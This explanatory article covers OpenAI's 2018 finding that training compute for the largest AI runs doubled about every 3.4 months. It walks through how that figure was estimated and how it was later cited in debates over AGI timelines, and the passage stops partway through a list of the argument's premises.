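# The 2018 finding that AI training compute was doubling every few months, and its use in arguments about timelines

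## Training compute, doubling times and timelines: the background

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, two researchers at the AI company OpenAI, reported in the post *AI and compute* that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012. They compared the total increase, more than 300,000-fold, with the sevenfold increase that would have come from doubling every two years, the traditional pace of computer chips.

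Forecasters cared about the finding because Amodei and Hernandez regarded computation as a key component of AI progress. They thought that if its use kept growing at that speed, people should prepare for systems far outside the capabilities of the day. OpenAI's leaders later used the finding to argue that nobody could rule out human-level AI within years. Critics used the same few quantities to reply that such growth would soon become unaffordable, or that the field was making fairly little progress for so much computation.

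### What a training run computes

A neural network is, in effect, a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The networks that Google used heavily in 2016 had between 5 million and 100 million weights each, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

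Training sets the network's weights. The computer runs an example through the network (the forward pass) and compares the output with the desired one. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error (the backward pass), and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with further examples, millions or billions of times.

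The cost of all this is easy to count, at least roughly. In a simple network each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition during the forward pass, so two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The reason, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, is that each layer now needs two calculations, one for its weights and one for its inputs, and each of them takes about as much work as the forward pass did. That makes six operations per weight per example. Epoch AI is a research group that keeps databases of AI models and hardware, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the resulting rule of thumb for language models:

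training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

The parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights. For a language model, an "example" is a token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 operations. Dividing that by six times the model's 175 billion parameters gives about 300 billion tokens. The total is enormous because it comes from multiplying two large numbers, the parameters and the training tokens.

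Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. By convention, it covers only the final training run, which produces the released model, and excludes earlier experiments. The "largest training runs" are those that used the most training compute for their time.

An ordinary processor would take too long to do this many calculations. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, works largely in sequence. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to draw images, does many calculations at once. This suits neural networks because most of their multiplications do not depend on one another. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in *AI Chips* (2020) that chips suited to AI were tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient at this work than CPUs. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU)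 is more specialised and is built to multiply large grids of numbers. The first version, in Google's data centres from 2015, only ran networks that were already trained. Google bought ordinary GPUs for training, according to Jouppi and colleagues. Later TPUs also trained models.

Even a single GPU is far too slow for a large run, so developers split the work across many chips, which is called parallel training. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a copy of the network and processes its own share of the examples. The chips then combine their corrections to the weights before the next step. They lose time waiting for data to travel between them, and past some point extra chips add little speed. Epoch AI estimates that chips in large runs typically reach 30 to 50% of their rated speed.

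### FLOP, FLOP/s and the petaflop/s-day

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Our World in Data (2025) describes FLOP as the predominant unit for training compute. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. The two are easy to confuse because many authors write "FLOPs" for the total number of operations and "FLOPS" for the speed.

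The 2018 analysis used a third unit, the petaflop/s-day. "Peta" means 10^15, a million billion. A petaflop/s-day is the work done by a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, and since a day has 86,400 seconds,

1 petaflop/s-day = 10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

Amodei and Hernandez rounded this to 10^20 and compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which is also a rate multiplied by a time.

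The FLOP used in a training run equal the number of chips multiplied by the time they ran, their rated speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. Epoch AI gives the example of iGPT-L, a version of the 2020 image model ImageGPT. Its training took the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 GPU running for roughly 2,500 days. The V100's rated speed is 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s. If it achieved 30% of that, the total is 2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 gives 94 petaflop/s-days.

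AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network at the start of the trend reported in 2018, used 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP in training, according to Epoch AI. That is 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, or under eight minutes on a machine running at one petaflop/s. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days.

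### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year, because it doubles 12/T times. Conversely, a quantity that grows g-fold a year has a doubling time of 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of g, in months. The middle row of the table shows the rate since 2020 that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives for frontier language models, which are those among the most compute-intensive at their release.

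| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to grow tenfold | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4-fold | 6.6 years | 5.7-fold |
| 5.2 months | about 5-fold | 17 months | about 3,000-fold |
| 3.4 months | about 11.5-fold | 11 months | about 205,000-fold |

The last column shows how a seemingly small difference in doubling time compounds. After five years, compute that doubles every 3.4 months has grown nearly 70 times as much as compute that doubles every 5.2 months.

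Training compute varies so widely that it is easier to measure in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A thousandfold rise is three orders of magnitude, and the training compute of AlexNet and Grok 4 differs by nine. Fivefold growth a year is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and doubling every 3.4 months is slightly more than one a year.

An ordinary chart cannot show such a range. If Grok 4 stood at the top of a page 25 centimetres high, GPT-3 would sit less than a fifth of a millimetre above the bottom edge, and everything earlier would be invisible. A logarithmic chart gives equal height to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 million to 100 million. Steady doubling appears as a straight line, a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper, and a change in the growth rate bends it. An error of a factor of two in a single estimate hardly matters. The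 drawback is that very fast growth can look gradual, since one more centimetre on the chart can represent ten times as many chips and, if chips have not become cheaper, ten times the cost.

### Moore's law, and growth that comes from spending

Moore's law was the benchmark for the 2018 finding. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and projected 65,000 per chip by 1975. He extrapolated from five data points, on a chart that, as EEJournal notes, already had a logarithmic axis. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Moore's law is an observed trend, not a law of nature, and is partly self-fulfilling because the industry came to treat the curve as a target that engineers had to meet,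 as the Computer History Museum's *1965* describes. An 18-month version also circulates. Amodei and Hernandez first used that version, in a passage quoted by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, and later replaced it with the two-year figure. By 2020 CSET judged that the law was slowing, because transistors had shrunk to a few atoms in width.

Moore was writing about cost. His figure was the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest to make, and Intel's *Press Kit* on the law still describes transistors doubling "with minimal rise in cost". So Moore's law loosely describes how much more computation a buyer gets for the same money, but it doesn't forecast how much anyone will spend.

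The computation in a training run depends on both:

compute per run = dollars spent × computation per dollar

The second factor is price-performance. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it as the FLOP/s that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys in a new GPU. A developer with enough funding can raise the first factor at will, by using more chips or running them for longer, but the second depends on the chip industry.

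Growth in training compute is growth in spending multiplied by growth in compute per dollar, so any two of these rates give the third. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth that OpenAI had reported "astoundingly fast" and compared it with the price of computation, which was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. At that rate, a dollar bought 1.2 to 1.8 times as much computation each year as the year before. If training compute grew 11.5-fold a year, spending on the largest run therefore had to grow 6.5- to 9.5-fold a year. More recently, Epoch AI has put growth in training compute at 5-fold a year since 2020 and growth in training costs at 3.5-fold, which implies that compute per dollar grew about 1.4-fold a year. This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate, based on chip sales, that price-performance has risen 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years,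 though the two periods differ.

A trend that comes mostly from spending can go much faster than Moore's law, because a company can multiply a small budget by ten in a single decision. It can also stop for reasons unrelated to engineering.

### AGI and timelines in 2018

"Timelines" are estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with similarly transformative effects, will arrive. They are best thought of as probabilities spread over future years. People with short timelines put substantial probability on the next few years, while those with long timelines put most of it decades away. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, calls the timeline to AGI uncertain and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces an early definition to 1997, which required systems to rival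 the human brain in complexity and speed and to be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation.

The best-known evidence on timelines was a survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). It asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences about "high-level machine intelligence", reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than OpenAI's. The combined forecast, made in 2016, gave a 50% chance within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. A survey in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), produced a similar forecast, with a 50% chance by 2060. The typical view in 2018 was therefore that human-level AI was decades away, with a small chance that it would arrive within one.

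The reliability of such answers is doubtful. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, which is logically much the same question as when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, but the 50% date was 122 years away instead of 45. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a long-term study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They also note that progress in some technologies, including computer hardware, has been "impressively regular" over long periods, even though nobody can predict individual breakthroughs.

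Compute appeals to forecasters because it can be counted. In their post for OpenAI, Amodei and Hernandez named three drivers of AI progress: better algorithms, data, and compute. The first two are hard to track, but they called compute "unusually quantifiable". Forecasters who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still agree on how many operations it took to train AlexNet, draw the same line through the same data points, and extend it.

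The trend line projects training compute in FLOP, so a forecaster who wants a date for AGI also has to assume how much training compute AGI would need. That amount is likely to fall as algorithmic efficiency improves, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less computation. Amodei and Hernandez made the weaker claim that, within many domains, more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance, and they added that massive compute sometimes just exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms.

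## How the 2018 analysis measured the trend

In their post for OpenAI, Amodei and Hernandez measured the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single GPU or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because they thought it most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. Data centre capacity is a different measure because a data centre can run many unrelated jobs at once. Individual training runs had also been far smaller than the large companies' hardware would have allowed, because it was difficult to split one run across many chips.

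### The fifteen systems

OpenAI charted fifteen systems, choosing ones that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate how much. The table lists them with OpenAI's published worked estimates, in petaflop/s-days. A dash means the post has no worked figure by that method.

| System | Date | Task | Counting operations | Chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
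| Dropout | June 2012 | image recognition | – | 0.0021 |
| AlexNet | Sept 2012 | image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Visualizing and Understanding Conv Nets | Nov 2013 | image recognition | – | 0.0062 |
| DQN | Dec 2013 | Atari video games | 0.000027 | – |
| Seq2Seq | Sept 2014 | translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Sept 2014 | image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| GoogleNet | Sept 2014 | image recognition | – | – |
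| DeepSpeech2 | Dec 2015 | speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| ResNets | Dec 2015 | image recognition | 0.117 | – |
| Neural Machine Translation | Sept 2016 | translation | – | 79 |
| Xception | Oct 2016 | image recognition | – | 5.0 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Nov 2016 | designing image networks | 22 | 31 |
| TI7 Dota 1v1 | Aug 2017 | the video game Dota 2 | – | – |
| AlphaGo Zero | Oct 2017 | Go | – | – |
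| AlphaZero | Dec 2017 | chess, shogi and Go | – | – |

Image recognition dominates the early years of the chart and games dominate 2017, so its two ends represent rather different kinds of computation. The post also has no worked calculation for AlphaGo Zero, the system behind the headline figure of a 300,000-fold increase.

These runs were large and well known, but not always the largest of their day. Epoch AI's later database lists an image model from July 2012 at 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP, slightly above AlexNet. It also lists AlphaGo Lee, a Go program that DeepMind published in January 2016, at 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, about as much as the architecture search in the table, which came ten months later. The 2018 chart includes neither of these, nor any runs that companies kept private, although Amodei and Hernandez suspected that training on AlphaGo Zero's scale might already be happening in commercial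 products.

### Two ways to estimate a run

For most of the systems, Amodei and Hernandez counted the arithmetic directly:

training compute = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × examples × passes through the data

The formula multiplies by 2 because each multiply-add is two operations, and by 3 to account for the backward pass. It starts from the number of operations rather than the number of weights because an image network applies the same weight at many positions in the picture, so counting six operations per weight would give far too low a total.

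AlexNet needs 0.75 billion multiply-adds to process one image, and it went through 1.2 million images 90 times:

0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI's post gives 4.7 × 10^17 operations, presumably from unrounded inputs, which is the 0.0054 petaflop/s-days in the table. The same calculation for the largest ResNet, with 11.4 billion multiply-adds per image and 128 passes through the images, gives 0.117 petaflop/s-days. ResNet therefore took about twenty times as much compute as AlexNet, mostly because it uses fifteen times as many operations per image.

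Many papers leave out details that this count requires. In those cases Amodei and Hernandez worked from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the fraction of the rated speed that the chips reached in practice. They usually assumed 33% for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, going by their own experience. AlexNet's designers had reported training for "between five and six days" on two GTX 580 GPUs, each with a rated speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.00158 petaflop/s:

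2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

The post rounds the total up to 500 × 10^15 operations, which makes 0.0058.

The assumed utilisation is the weak point of this method, since papers seldom report it. Amodei and Hernandez used a different figure where they knew more, such as 50% for DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser whose paper listed Amodei as first author. As a check, they calculated both estimates wherever they could. The table has five such pairs, and the widest gap is between 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days for the architecture search. The check is a little weaker than it looks for Seq2Seq, because the factors in the published operation count multiply to 0.13 petaflop/s-days, not the 0.085 that the post reports. That difference is still well within the factor of 2 to 3 they aimed for. In most cases they also confirmed the numbers with the people who had built the system.

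The analysis counts every addition or multiplication as one operation, whatever the precision of the numbers, so the total does not reflect savings from low-precision arithmetic. It also excludes ensembles, which combine the outputs of several separately trained networks.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) later used the same two methods on a much larger collection of 123 systems. They tried both methods on a few of the papers, and the results differed by up to about a factor of two.

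### The fitted line and the 300,000-fold headline

Amodei and Hernandez then drew a line of best fit through the points on a logarithmic chart and read the doubling time from its slope. They did not describe the fitting procedure further or give a margin of error for the doubling time itself. A later fit suggests that the margin is wide. Using 31 systems from the same period, Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months.

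Carey puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about 320,000 times AlexNet's 0.0058 (or 344,000 times, using the other AlexNet estimate). A 320,000-fold rise is 18.3 doublings, which took just under 61 months, from the end of September 2012 to the middle of October 2017. The two end points alone thus imply a doubling every 3.3 months, very close to the 3.4 months given by the line through all the systems.

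This also shows why Amodei and Hernandez could use such rough estimates. If they were wrong by a factor of three at both ends, in opposite directions, the rise could be as small as 36,000-fold or as large as 2.9 million-fold, but the doubling time would only move between 2.8 and 4.0 months. Even the slower rate would still be much faster than Moore's law.

### Choices larger than the stated error

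A few of the data points depend on decisions about what counts as part of a training run, and those decisions can change the compute estimate by far more than a factor of three.

Google's neural architecture search was a program that designed networks for recognising images. It proposed a design, trained a network of that design, measured its accuracy and used the result to propose better ones. OpenAI's estimate covers all 12,800 networks trained in the process:

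50 passes × 50,000 images × 10 × 10^9 multiply-adds × 12,800 networks × 2 × 3 ≈ 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP

Each network used about 0.0017 petaflop/s-days, a third of AlexNet's total. Counting only one network would move the point down by four orders of magnitude, from near the top of the chart for 2016 to below where the chart starts in 2012. Counting all 12,800 is defensible because the program that proposed the designs was learning from their results. Epoch AI gives a similar figure for the search, 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP. However, counting every network seems inconsistent with the decision to ignore ensembles, and most developers train many trial networks before the final one without anybody adding them to the total.

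The data point for Google's translation system relies on a guessed multiplier. The paper reports training on 96 K80 GPUs for nine days, which comes to 2.4 petaflop/s-days. But Google's production version was trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data, in one pass instead of ten, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much computation. Amodei and Hernandez multiplied by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100, to reach 79 petaflop/s-days. The true multiplier could be three times smaller or larger. Epoch AI's figure of 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 76 petaflop/s-days, is so close to the unrounded product of the same inputs that it probably comes from the same calculation and is not independent confirmation.

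The 300,000-fold rise in compute since AlexNet depends on the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and it ran its network hundreds of times to choose each move. This self-play produced the training examples but didn't adjust any weights. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 250 times less. Its list doesn't explain the lower number, but most likely it leaves out the self-play and covers only the passes that adjusted the weights. By that count, AlphaGo Zero used about 1,400 times as much compute as AlexNet, rather than 300,000 times.

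The 2018 count seems better for most purposes. DeepMind could not have trained the program without computing those games, and it had to obtain the chips to do so. But this count makes the comparison with AlexNet slightly uneven, because people took and labelled the photographs AlexNet trained on, and their work isn't counted as computation.

DeepMind's Atari player, DQN, sits at the bottom of the chart. It used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, one two-hundredth of AlexNet's total, though it came out more than a year later. Synced's *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months* (2018) includes a comment from the journalist Dave Gershgorn, who found this the most interesting part of the chart. It is hard to see how DQN met the requirement of using a lot of compute for its time. A low point near the early end also makes a fitted line steeper, so if Amodei and Hernandez included DQN in the fit, it shortened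 their doubling time somewhat.

OpenAI left out some famous results that needed little compute, and listed six of them in an appendix. The most striking is *Attention Is All You Need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design used in GPT-3 and its successors. It took 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, four months later, took about 21,000 times as much. The appendix also lists generative adversarial networks, an influential way of producing images, at less than 0.006, and word2vec, which represents words as lists of numbers, at less than 0.00045. OpenAI's post calls these results immaterial to the quantitative analysis, which is fair because the aim was to track the largest runs. But this means the trend line doesn't show how much compute an important new idea requires.

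### Why the runs grew

Amodei and Hernandez divided the history into four eras by what limited the size of a run.

- Before 2012, researchers rarely used GPUs for machine learning, and any of the results on the chart would have been difficult to achieve.
- From 2012 to 2014, few groups had the infrastructure to train on many GPUs. Most results used one to eight, with rated speeds of 1 to 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, for totals of 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days.
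- From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs of 5 to 10 × 10^12 FLOP/s and reached 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. Spreading the examples over still more chips brought diminishing returns, so larger runs had limited value.
- In 2016 and 2017, new methods and faster hardware raised these limits greatly, at least for some applications.

The new methods all let more chips work usefully at the same time. A bigger batch, meaning more examples between adjustments of the weights, lets more chips share each step. Architecture search trains its candidate networks in parallel. Expert iteration, the approach behind AlphaGo Zero, uses a slow search through possible moves to find better play than the network would choose alone, then trains the network to imitate that play. Thousands of chips can play the necessary games independently. Google's TPUs and faster connections between chips also helped.

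Better chips accounted for part of the growth, but OpenAI's post says it mattered more that researchers were "repeatedly finding ways to use more chips in parallel" and were willing to pay for them. This was also one reason Amodei and Hernandez thought the growth could continue for several more years. The day after the post was published, Synced instead attributed the growth largely to hardware development.

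The published inputs support Amodei and Hernandez. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for five and a half days, and the architecture search ran on 800 GPUs for 28 days. The search used 400 times as many chips for about five times as long, but each chip's rated speed was only 2.7 times higher. Multiplying these factors gives a rise of about 5,400-fold, of which faster chips contributed less than a factor of three. Rated speed is not the same as speed per dollar, but the gap is too large for that difference to change the conclusion.

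Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, later split the whole 300,000-fold increase in a similar way. They attributed to hardware the improvement that Moore's law would have delivered, and everything else to spending and parallelisation. If hardware's share is the sevenfold rise in OpenAI's post, about 43,000-fold remains. The split assumes the rate of hardware progress rather than measuring it, so it may somewhat understate the contribution of specialised chips. Hernandez and Brown did not try to separate spending from parallelisation because the two are coupled. In a fixed time, a researcher can use only as many GPUs as the budget allows and the training method can put to good use.

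Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, told Synced that the same chart showed only that resources were becoming more available to researchers, since technical people like "playing with bigger toys". Amodei and Hernandez gave a similar account of where the growth came from, but they and Howard disagreed over whether the extra computation was useful.

### Two corrections and an addendum

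OpenAI changed its Moore's law baseline from 18 months to two years and also corrected the doubling time for AI training compute. *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (AI Impacts, 2018) preserves the original wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months.

The correction from 3.5 to 3.4 months only fixed the rounding of the fitted doubling time, which the caption of the original chart already gave as 3.43 months. It raises the annual growth from 10.8-fold to 11.5-fold, and Amodei and Hernandez described the trend as roughly a factor of ten a year. Early commentators, including Carey, used 3.5 months, and their results would hardly differ with the corrected figure.

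The new baseline sharpened the contrast with Moore's law by lowering the increase that ordinary chip progress would have produced since 2012 from 12-fold to sevenfold. Sevenfold is still slightly high, because it corresponds to about 67 months of growth, roughly the time from AlexNet to the publication of the post. Doubling every two years over the 61 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero gives just under sixfold. These differences are small compared with the 300,000-fold increase in training compute.

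In November 2019, Girish Sastry and three colleagues at OpenAI extended the analysis back to 1959 by estimating the training compute of about ten older systems. These included the perceptron, an early artificial neural network from 1959; LeNet-5, which read handwritten digits, from 1998; and TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon. Where they could, they rebuilt the models in software and counted the operations automatically. Old papers often omit hardware details, so the team aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

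They found that compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, and every 3.4 months after that. Doubling every two years for 53 years multiplies compute by about 100 million, so even if the estimates at both ends were wrong by a factor of ten, the doubling time would still be between 1.6 and 2.7 years. Sevilla and colleagues, using 19 systems from before 2010, found a similar doubling time of 21 months.

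A doubling every two years is about what researchers would get by spending the same amount on each new generation of computers. If that explains the older trend, spending per run changed little for half a century and then began to climb steeply around 2012. In the addendum to OpenAI's post, however, Sastry and colleagues suggested that the older trend reflected both how much compute the systems of the time could use and how much people were willing to spend, and they warned against drawing strong conclusions from the data alone.

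The booms and busts of AI research hardly show in the older data. This may be partly because the addendum covers only systems that learn. It leaves out expert systems, programs that apply rules written by people, which attracted much of the investment in earlier decades.

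## How the trend was used to argue that short timelines deserve weight

In their post for OpenAI, Amodei and Hernandez wrote that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". They did not forecast how long it would last, and warned that past trends alone were not enough to predict this. But they argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability made it critical to start addressing safety and malicious uses of AI immediately, because policymakers who waited would react too late.

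Amodei and Hernandez had several reasons to expect more growth. Many startups were developing AI chips, and some promised a large gain in operations per watt, which tends to track operations per dollar, within a year or two. New ways of using many chips at once could also be combined. If an architecture search trains 100 networks at a time, and large batches let each network use 100 chips, the search can use 10,000 chips. Money did not seem to be an immediate limit either. They believed that the hardware for the largest runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also used most of their neural-network computation to run finished models, so they could move some of those chips to training or afford much larger fleets. Eventually, cost would limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency.

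These are good reasons to expect growth, but none of them implies a doubling time as short as 3.4 months. In the 2019 addendum, Sastry and colleagues said they were very uncertain about future compute use, but found it hard to be confident that the rapid rise would stop.

### The House hearing of June 2018

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, presented the finding at a US House of Representatives hearing on 26 June 2018. In April, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, had already made AI measurement and forecasting one of three topics in his testimony to another House subcommittee (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2018). The June hearing was meant to explain the difference between narrow and general AI and to examine research towards AGI, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2018). Barbara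 Comstock, who chaired it, said in her opening statement that AGI was decades away.

In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman argued that AGI could come sooner than people commonly expected. He discussed the three drivers of progress that Amodei and Hernandez had named. He wrote that data was becoming less of a constraint, because new systems could learn from unlabelled text, such as books, or use simulations to generate their own training examples. Compute was growing fast, and he expected the trend to continue. OpenAI was tracking more than 45 hardware startups, most of which were using proven technologies and did not need a breakthrough such as quantum computing. The third driver was algorithms, and Brockman wrote that OpenAI did not know whether near-term improvements in them, together with the "incoming tsunami of compute", would be enough for AGI. He thought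 it seemed "unwise to be too confident in either direction".

Brockman was bolder when he spoke, according to the committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He said OpenAI expected the doubling to continue for another five years on hardware that was already proven. He compared the growth to a phone battery whose life had gone from one day to 800 years and would reach 100 million years after five more years. The arithmetic is right. A 300,000-fold increase turns one day into about 820 years, and five more years of doubling every 3.5 months multiply that by about 145,000, to nearly 120 million years. He said nobody knew whether this would be enough for AGI, but "we can't confidently rule it out".

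The forecast had become stronger by the time of the hearing. In the post, Amodei and Hernandez had only warned against confidence that the trend would stop. Brockman predicted in his written statement that the trend would continue, but he attached the five-year horizon to a weaker claim, that current technology allowed "substantial increases in compute each year". Compute that doubled every year would satisfy that claim, but it would grow 32-fold in five years instead of 145,000-fold. Carey soon doubted the five-year forecast because of the cost, and growth did turn out slower. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a doubling time of five to six months for 2010 to 2024.

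Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and evaluates federal programmes for Congress, told the same hearing that general AI was "unlikely to be fully achieved for decades if at all". His written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (Persons 2018), attributes a similar view only to "some observers". It summarises a GAO report that drew on a meeting of 21 experts in July 2017, ten months before OpenAI published its analysis. Persons also sent answers after the hearing, which the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology printed with the full record. In them he said that the GAO's work had not explicitly focused on narrow AI versus AGI. He was therefore repeating a common opinion rather than giving the GAO's own forecast.

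Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on one of the subcommittees, asked both men about their disagreement. Brockman said that too much of the debate relied on emotion and intuition, and that measured trends were a better guide. But he said the growth in compute "doesn't mean that it's going to happen soon", only that nobody could rule it out, and that for the next five years forecasters would be "in a fog". Persons replied that many people in the field were mildly sceptical of fast progress towards general AI. He said human intelligence is very hard to mimic, especially when nobody has properly defined or understood it.

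Persons did not dispute OpenAI's figures, but he doubted that compute was the main thing missing. His position is also compatible with Brockman's, since an event with a 10% chance of happening within a few years is unlikely but can't be ruled out. Neither man gave a probability, so the size of their disagreement is unknown. They were also describing slightly different things. Persons's general AI had to match people across the whole range of situations they deal with, while OpenAI's AGI had to outperform them at most economically valuable work.

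The other two expert witnesses gave the compute trend little weight. Jaime Carbonell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called AGI "an aspirational goal" in a written statement and said that existing systems had to be retrained from scratch for each new task. A person who can drive a car adapts to a small truck after a few awkward moments, but a self-driving car's software might crash the truck. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University cautioned against focusing on AGI and wrote that researchers did not agree on whether the distinction between AI and AGI made sense.

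Some members of Congress found the trend persuasive. Bill Foster, who had used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, said the algorithms had changed little since then but the difference in computing power was "breathtaking". He expected a huge leap forward even without brilliant new ideas.

### Sutskever's talk and the timeline papers

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and research director, made a stronger claim at the AI Frontiers Conference in November 2018. He said OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that "near term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility". According to Synced's *OpenAI Founder* (2018), he argued mainly from results. The error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.1% in 2016. A common score for English-to-French translation rose from 37 to 45 in four years. Networks could generate convincing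 images and beat professionals at Go and Dota 2. Sutskever then said the 300,000-fold rise in compute explained much of this progress.

This is a better argument than the compute chart alone, because it includes evidence of what the systems could do. However, every result on the list is from a narrow task, and progress on many narrow tasks is only indirect evidence about generality. Synced noted that reasoning, abstraction and robustness were still unsolved, and quoted the psychologist Gary Marcus, who saw deep learning as "one tool among many" and doubted that it could produce AGI by itself. Sutskever offered no guarantee or date. He said of computers matching people in every way, "We don't know when it's going to happen", in the Voices in AI interview *A Conversation with Ilya Sutskever*.

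Other forecasts at the time varied widely. In 2018, the publisher Packt printed an informal survey in which 18 prominent figures in AI guessed when human-level AI would arrive and five more declined to guess. The dates ranged from 2029, given by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, to 2200, given by the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

Alexey Turchin uses the trend in a paper on timelines, *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*. He argues that planners should look for the earliest plausible date of dangerous AI rather than the median, just as an engineer wants to know how soon a bridge might collapse. Dangerous AI here means any system powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe, whether or not it is AGI. A society that prepares for the median date will be too late in half of all cases, so Turchin proposes planning for the date by which the probability of dangerous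 AI reaches 5%.

Turchin uses the compute trend to answer the objection that the price of computation on GPUs was falling only tenfold every 10 to 16 years, which suggests slow progress. He replies that chip prices are the wrong measure because researchers were also getting bigger budgets and bigger machines, and that OpenAI's 3.5-month doubling reflects all of these changes. He treats hardware as a rough proxy for performance, partly because animals with more neurons in the cortex tend to be more capable, and concludes that dangerous AI could arrive within 10 to 20 years.

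But Turchin's 5% date does not depend on the compute trend. It comes from the survey by Grace and colleagues, which he reads as showing that the probability of human-level AI rises by about 1.25 percentage points a year, reaching 5% after four years. The trend only makes the survey's early dates more believable.

*Thoughts on short timelines*, an essay on a site about the risk of future suffering, takes the opposite view. It argues that if AGI were less than ten years away, ground-breaking results should be appearing all the time. They were not, so the essay concludes that progress was too slow, though it allows that progress might speed up sharply later. Someone who believed in the compute trend could say they expected this speed-up, since most of the growth in a fast exponential comes at the end. In five years of doubling every 3.4 months, more than 90% of the total growth takes place in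 the final year.

### The argument, premise by premise

OpenAI's leaders never set the argument out formally. In its most careful version, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training compute drives capability: with current methods, more compute tends to produce more capable systems.
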